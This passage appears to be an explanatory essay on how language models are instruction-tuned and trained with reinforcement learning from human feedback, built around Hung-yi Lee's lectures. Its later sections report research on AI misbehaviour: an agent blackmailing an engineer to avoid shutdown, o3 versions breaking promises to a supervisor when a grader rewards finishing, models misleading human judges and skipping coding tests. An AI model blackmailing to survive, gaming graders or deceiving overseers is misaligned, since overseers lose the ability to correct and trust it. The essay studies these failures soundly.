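accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3(K/D) − 8.3(U/D)

D is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores about 40.6%, and one that has learned all of them scores about 36.4%.

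Long training only on facts the model didn't know did far more damage. When the researchers stopped early, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about the facts it knew best, but after 50 passes through the data it correctly answered only 55.8%. Lee points out to his students that the best training examples were facts the base model sometimes got right. Examples it always got right helped less.

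This supports Lee's idiom, at least for short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues describe tuning as a way to use existing knowledge more efficiently. How pretraining stores the facts also matters, because in the biography experiment tuning could not bring out facts stored in the wrong form.

### Style and skill

Human ratings like those in the LIMA study can mislead. Gudibande and colleagues tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on large collections of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the models had gained little or nothing on tests of knowledge and programming. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not.

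This is consistent with Lee's view that the base model matters most, but it weakens the case that 1,000 examples bring a model close to GPT-4, because that case also relied on what raters preferred. The one exception to the disappointing results was that training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of one kind of factual question made the model considerably better at answering such questions. Tuning can therefore improve a narrow ability, even if it doesn't improve every ability at once.

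Later research found more such improvements. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 examples were enough to fix a model's style and formatting on mathematics and multi-step questions. The answers could look right and still be wrong, and reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the superficial part of alignment and added it to a base model. This removed nearly all toxic output, but the model still did worse than the fully aligned one on mathematics and factual accuracy.

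The dispute is partly about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics assume that a model that already has a capability should need very little tuning to reach its best performance, so they count a long, steady improvement as evidence against the hypothesis. Someone who thinks the base model already has any skill that tuning can bring out would not count it as such. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) offers a compromise, in which a little tuning taught a small model the form of an answer and later reinforcement learning improved its reasoning.

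Lee concluded in 2025 that alignment mostly strengthens what a model already knows and that new skills are hard to learn at this stage. The evidence is stronger for the claim about knowledge than for the claim about skills.

### Where the dots go

In 2025 Lee added that where you put the dots matters (但點的位置很重要). One of his examples is a set of questions from Ruozhiba (弱智吧), a Chinese forum for absurd questions. One question is why a bank card is still frozen after a night in a pressure cooker, and the model answer is that only the bank can unfreeze it.

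Anthropic has since published much stronger evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from fictional tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Tuning it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

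A very different dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as this one of 85 million. In it, Claude gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the AI itself is never tempted. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

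These results support Lee's remark about the dots but complicate his mountain argument. Training a strong pretrained model on ten thousand good examples mostly failed to teach it the broader lesson, even on very similar tests. A good starting point makes sensible generalisation more likely, but the examples still have to show what should generalise. The tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their methods work.

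They also found that Claude learned the contents of its constitution better from ordinary documents than from the same information in chat form. Their explanation, which is close to Lee's division of labour, is that a model is used to taking in knowledge from documents and learns from chats mainly how to apply it.

"Pointers from a master" (名師指點) suits this stage fairly well. A master who corrects a trained fighter's stance does not give the fighter more muscle, and the correction is more useful if it comes with a reason. Lee's newer comparison with going to school fits less well, because people go to school largely to learn new things.

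### ChatGPT as the master

Lee's 2024 slides show how ChatGPT can replace a person as the master (以 ChatGPT 為師). The developer asks ChatGPT to list tasks, such as writing emails, then to invent inputs for each task, such as inviting Professor Lee to give a talk, and finally to write the answers.

Lee cites *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) for this procedure, but that paper had the original GPT-3, rather than ChatGPT, write its own training data. Starting from 175 human-written tasks, the model produced about 52,000 instructions, and a program removed near-duplicates and obvious failures. Only 54% of a sample of 200 were correct in every respect. Tuning on this data nevertheless raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8.

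This may be better evidence for Lee's idiom than his own version of the procedure, because a stronger teacher could pass on abilities that the student lacks, and GPT-3 had no stronger teacher here. Apart from the 175 starting tasks and the filtering, GPT-3 generated all of its own instruction-tuning data.

For most developers, the obstacle was getting a pretrained model at all. They could buy answers from ChatGPT, but without good initial parameters, those answers would lead back to the rule about 最. Meta removed this obstacle in 2023 by releasing LLaMA. Alpaca and Vicuna soon followed, built on LLaMA and answers from OpenAI's models. Lee's 2025 slides give the size of each dataset and the approximate cost of training, not counting the cost of producing and cleaning the data:

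| Model | Starting model | Examples | Training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 52,000 | $100 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 70,000 | $140 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | $450 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | under $50 |

Lee announced the start of an era in which anyone could tune a large language model. He also pointed students to OpenAI's terms of use as a possible risk of learning from ChatGPT.

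### What further training can undo

Tuning a finished chat model can also damage it. In *Post-Training & Forgetting*, Lee describes how Llama 2's chat version tended to reply in English, so his group trained it on Chinese text. The new model replied in Chinese, but it also complied with a harmful request that the original had refused, although nobody had trained it to be less safe. Lee cites other research in which tuning weakened refusals without the users intending it.

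Other abilities can disappear in the same way. Lee's group taught a LLaMA model to understand speech. After one pass through the data, the model often misjudged a speaker's emotion but answered in the requested format. After three passes, it judged emotion more accurately but ignored the format. Lee compares further training to brain surgery, and this kind of forgetting to a successful operation in which the patient dies.

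LoRA reduces the damage, but the model also learns less of the new task. Mixing in some of the earlier training data works well, and Lee says 5% can be enough. But Meta released Llama 2's parameters without its training data, so outside developers have none to mix in. They can instead have the original model write examples and train on those along with the new ones. Lee's group tried this with GPT-2 in 2019.

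The group also found a way to restore refusals without further training. They trained the base model on Chinese, then added the difference that Meta's alignment had made to each parameter:

new parameters = Chinese-trained base + (chat − base)

The combined model refused the same harmful request, this time in Chinese. Merging models like this does not always work. Lee advises developers to change a model's parameters only when they cannot get what they need by changing its input.

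## The third stage: reinforcement learning from human feedback

### Judging instead of writing

In the third stage, the model writes the answers and people only judge them. Lee's 2024 slides, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, contrast this with instruction tuning from the perspectives of the model and the people who supply the data.

People find it easier to judge a text than to write one, and they can sometimes judge a text they couldn't have written. Lee's example is the *lüshi* (律詩), a classical Chinese poem in a fixed form. Few people can write a good one, but anyone who knows that the form has eight lines can spot a poem of the wrong length. In Lee's November 2025 slides, ChatGPT 5.1 writes a poem with this mistake.

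A judgement also carries less information than a written answer. The person who counted the lines knows what is wrong with the poem, but the training program receives only a low score. Lee jokes that the model is left guessing whether the mood wasn't profound enough or the theme wasn't grand enough.

### One wrong token

For the model, the difference lies in what training grades. Lee writes the loss for the first two stages as

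L = Σᵢ lᵢ

and for the third as

L = −Σᵢ rᵢ

Here lᵢ is the loss for one token, and rᵢ is the reward, a score for one complete answer. The answer "Yushan" might get +1, and "OK, no problem" in reply to a harmful request might get −1. Training minimises L, and the minus sign means that higher rewards give a lower L.

Suppose a user asks for help with something harmful, and the correct answer is 我不可以教你 ("I cannot teach you"). The answer 我很可以教你 ("I certainly can teach you") differs by only one token, so it is nearly perfect when judged token by token, even though it is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

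Two models can have almost the same loss but differ greatly in how often they refuse. In an invented example, one model gives 不 ("not") a probability of 0.2 and the other five tokens 0.95 each, for a total loss of about 1.87. Another gives all six tokens 0.73, for a loss of about 1.89. After 我, the first model continues with the refusal only 20% of the time, while the second does so 73% of the time.

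Lee concludes that the first two stages evaluate only the process and not the result (只問過程，不問結果), and that the third does the reverse. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the token losses add up to the negative log of the whole answer's probability. However, these losses don't measure how much each token matters to the reader.

Reinforcement learning also takes its training text from the model itself, whereas in instruction tuning a teacher supplies it. The teacher's way of solving a problem may not suit the student. Lee imagines a model that tends to use method A on a mathematics problem, while the teacher's answer uses method B. Instruction tuning pushes the model towards B regardless. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts succeed, which Lee compares to the Confucian ideal of teaching each student according to aptitude (因材施教).

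### From a score to a gradient

A program can calculate the exact gradient of a token loss but not of a human score, because nobody has a formula for how a small change in the parameters would shift the person's opinion. Lee notes on his slide that "the person has already left!" (人已經離開了!), and even a person who stayed probably couldn't say how much a tiny change was worth.

Policy-gradient methods get round this by changing the probability of an answer instead of its score. If the model gives answer y the probability p(y), and the answer earns r(y), the average reward is

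J = Σ p(y) r(y)

summed over all possible answers. The scores are fixed numbers, so only the probabilities depend on the parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇ln p, the gradient is

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ln p(y)

This is an average over the answers the model produces, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers and having them scored. The term ∇ln p(y) also appears in the first two stages. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the result is the cross-entropy gradient with each answer weighted by its reward.

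Suppose a toy model has two possible answers, "Yushan" with probability 0.4 and "I don't know" with probability 0.6, and one parameter that sets the balance between them. With a learning rate of 0.5, sampling "Yushan" and giving it a reward of +1 raises its probability to about 0.47. Sampling "I don't know" and giving it −1 also raises the probability of "Yushan", to about 0.45.

Lee explains the training without formulas. If an answer was good, training treats each of its tokens as correct and pulls the model closer (拉近). If it was bad, training pushes the model away from each token (拉遠). This also penalizes harmless tokens in a bad answer, but much of that penalty cancels out over many answers. For example, the refusal and the harmful answer above both begin with 我, so a +1 and a −1 cancel there. They differ at the next position, where training makes 不 more likely and 很 less likely.

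Real methods refine the simple rule, which would reinforce two answers scoring 5 and 1 because both scores are positive. Subtracting the average gives +2 and −2, so only the better answer is reinforced. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes this kind of comparison among several answers to the same question. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, limits how much one update can change the model.

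### AlphaGo and the Zhenlong problem

Lee explains the same idea through AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It takes an unfinished game and outputs the next move, just as a language model takes an unfinished text and outputs the next token. Choosing each move is a classification problem, and the program generates a whole game by solving one such problem after another.

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts' moves from game records, a step Lee compares with pretraining and instruction tuning. AlphaGo then played against other versions of itself, and training raised the probability of moves from games it won and lowered the probability of moves from games it lost. Most moves received no reward of their own because the result came only at the end of the game.

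Lee cites the Zhenlong problem (珍瓏棋局) from Jin Yong's martial-arts novel *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* to show why the final outcome matters more than each step. A master sets a Go problem to find a successor, and a young monk named Xuzhu solves it by accident, as Wuxia Society's *Xuzhu* recounts. He shuts his eyes and places a stone that kills a large group of his own side's stones. The onlookers think the move is absurd, but the space it opens makes the win possible. A program trained only to imitate sensible moves would be very unlikely to play it, but one rewarded for winning could learn to.

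The example suits Go better than most questions people ask a chatbot, because a good answer to those rarely needs a terrible first sentence. Lee's more ordinary example is a request for help hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi. An answer that begins "Please use…" continues the text naturally at every step, but it is the wrong answer.

RLHF differs from AlphaGo in where the reward comes from. The rules of Go determine who won, so a program can play millions of games without asking anyone. No such rules determine whether an answer is good. Lee's slide labels this step "needs a human" (需要人類), and human time is limited.

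### The reward model

The usual solution is to train a second model to imitate the judges. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT in several steps.

First, the models wrote between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a labeller ranked the answers to each request. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

The reward model began as a copy of an instruction-tuned model. The researchers removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a single number for a request and an answer. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because it took less computation and the largest reward models could be unstable in training.

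For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this way of describing comparisons to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the preferred answer scores 5 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.982 and the loss is 0.018. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 4.018. Equal scores give 0.693.

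Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 105 and 101 would work equally well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

The finished reward model can improve answers without further training of the language model. In one of Lee's examples, a language model writes three answers, the reward model scores them 1, 5 and 10, and the user sees only the one scored 10. In RLHF proper, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO adjusts the language model's parameters. Lee calls this learning from a virtual human (向虛擬人類學習).

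The virtual human predicted people's preferences about as well as a real person would. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. The third stage also made a large difference. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the version with instruction tuning alone in about 73% of comparisons. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

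### Learning too much from the virtual human

One of Lee's slides shows, probably by accident, how a reward model can go wrong. When the question is which mountain is the world's highest, "I don't know the answer to this question" gets a low score and "the Himalayas" gets a high one. The second answer is wrong, but it sounds more helpful than admitting ignorance.

Reinforcement learning exploits such mistakes because it reinforces any answer with an undeserved high score. Lee warns that learning too much from the virtual human is harmful, citing *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and varied how hard they optimised for the reward model's score. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries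 less. Eventually the scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

The usual remedy is to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point:

adjusted reward = r − β ln(p_new/p_start)

Here p_start is the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave the answer, p_new is its current probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 loses only about 0.09 points. A strange answer that has risen from one in a million to 0.5 loses about 1.3, so it needs a much higher score to be worth learning. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained to judge, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

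A model can also learn a general strategy of doing whatever its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training.

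The researchers therefore separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants by training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that the leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish the task without it.

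| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had read that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it had read that the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. In 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on programming style also tended to grow during training, while other authorities' influence changed little.

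Users never had access to these versions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the released o3 would break a promise. The invented documents also described an automatic grader, not a reward model that imitates people. The result still makes Lee's warning more serious. Stiennon's problem was a faulty grader, but a model that is trying to please its grader can score perfectly under a good one and then behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a blog post on the same work, adds that Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

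### DPO and AI feedback

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is complicated, and Lee's slides list alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the language model's own change in probability as the reward, which WalkingLabs' *Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives as

r = β ln(p_new/p_start)

Putting this into the pairwise loss gives a formula that ordinary gradient descent can minimise directly. Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss to 0.626. In its basic form, though, DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs rather than a steady supply of the model's new attempts, so Lee's comparison with individual teaching fits it less well.

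AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model. Lee justifies this with the argument he also applies to people, that generating is hard and criticising is relatively easy (生成困難、批評相對容易). A model may notice a fault in an answer even if it could not have avoided that fault while writing. People then don't have to judge each answer, but somebody still has to decide what the model should look for. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which Lee cites, people wrote a list of principles and a model used them to compare answers.

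### Helpfulness against safety

Lee ends the 2024 lecture with two open problems, one of which is how to define "good". In his example, a model is asked how to make gunpowder and answers, "I can't teach you, it's too dangerous." A reward model for safety gives this answer a high score, while a reward model for helpfulness gives it a low one. Lee also shows GPT-4, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3 Opus side by side and notes that rewording a question can greatly change the answers.

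OpenAI had faced the same conflict with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what they really cared about. They left the resulting design decisions to future work.

For *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained the two reward models in Lee's example, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It used the safety score if the request came from the safety set or the answer scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A single reward model has to learn this trade-off from its labellers' preferences, whereas Meta's rule makes the trade-off explicit, so developers can inspect and change it. But Meta still had to choose the 0.15 threshold, and preference data can't show that it suits both a chemistry teacher and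 a teenager.

### When people cannot judge

The other problem Lee raises is what to do when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. An appendix slide adds the case in which their judgement is wrong.

RLHF can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often.

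For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. *RLHF* (Wang, 2025) quotes the announcement of QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. For mathematics, the team replaced the traditional reward model with a verifier that checks whether the final answer is correct. Code can similarly be run against tests. These checks provide a result that follows from rules, which the AlphaGo comparison lacked, and allow training on problems too hard for most labellers.

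An automatic check covers only what it measures. A model can reach the correct final number through faulty reasoning, or pass a coding test by finding a way to skip it. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat in roughly this way, and when Højmark and colleagues tested it, the grader's influence on its coding style was more than twice as strong as in the unmodified model. There is also no automatic check for whether an essay is good or advice about a divorce is sound.

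For those tasks, researchers try to help human judges make better decisions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. However, one side always had the right answer and could quote the story to prove it. Debate helps judges less when the dispute is about values or when only an expert can understand the evidence.

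### New abilities or old ones?

If the pretrained model is uncut jade, reinforcement learning should mostly bring out abilities it already has. To support this, Lee's 2025 slides cite *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), in which Karan and Du got much better answers from base models without further training.

The method favours complete answers to which the base model gives a high probability. It raises each answer's probability to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 but leads to six different answers at 0.1 each, while another has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. Applying the power of 4 to the openings alone would give the first a probability of about 84%, but applying it to whole answers gives the second about 98%. On mathematics, programming and science questions, the method performed nearly as well as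 reinforcement learning and sometimes better, although each answer took much more computation.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts.

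On the other side, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks in *ProRL*. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt. The improved reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* also supports this side.

Whether training adds a new ability depends partly on what counts as already having one. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, the model already had the ability if rare successes count, but any user would consider it new. The policy gradient supports Lee's view at the beginning of training, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces. But each round changes which answers the model is likely to produce, so a long run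 can reach solutions that the base model would almost never have produced. Karan and Du's result is strong evidence that much of the gain on ordinary benchmarks comes from choosing better among answers the base model can already produce, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training can add.
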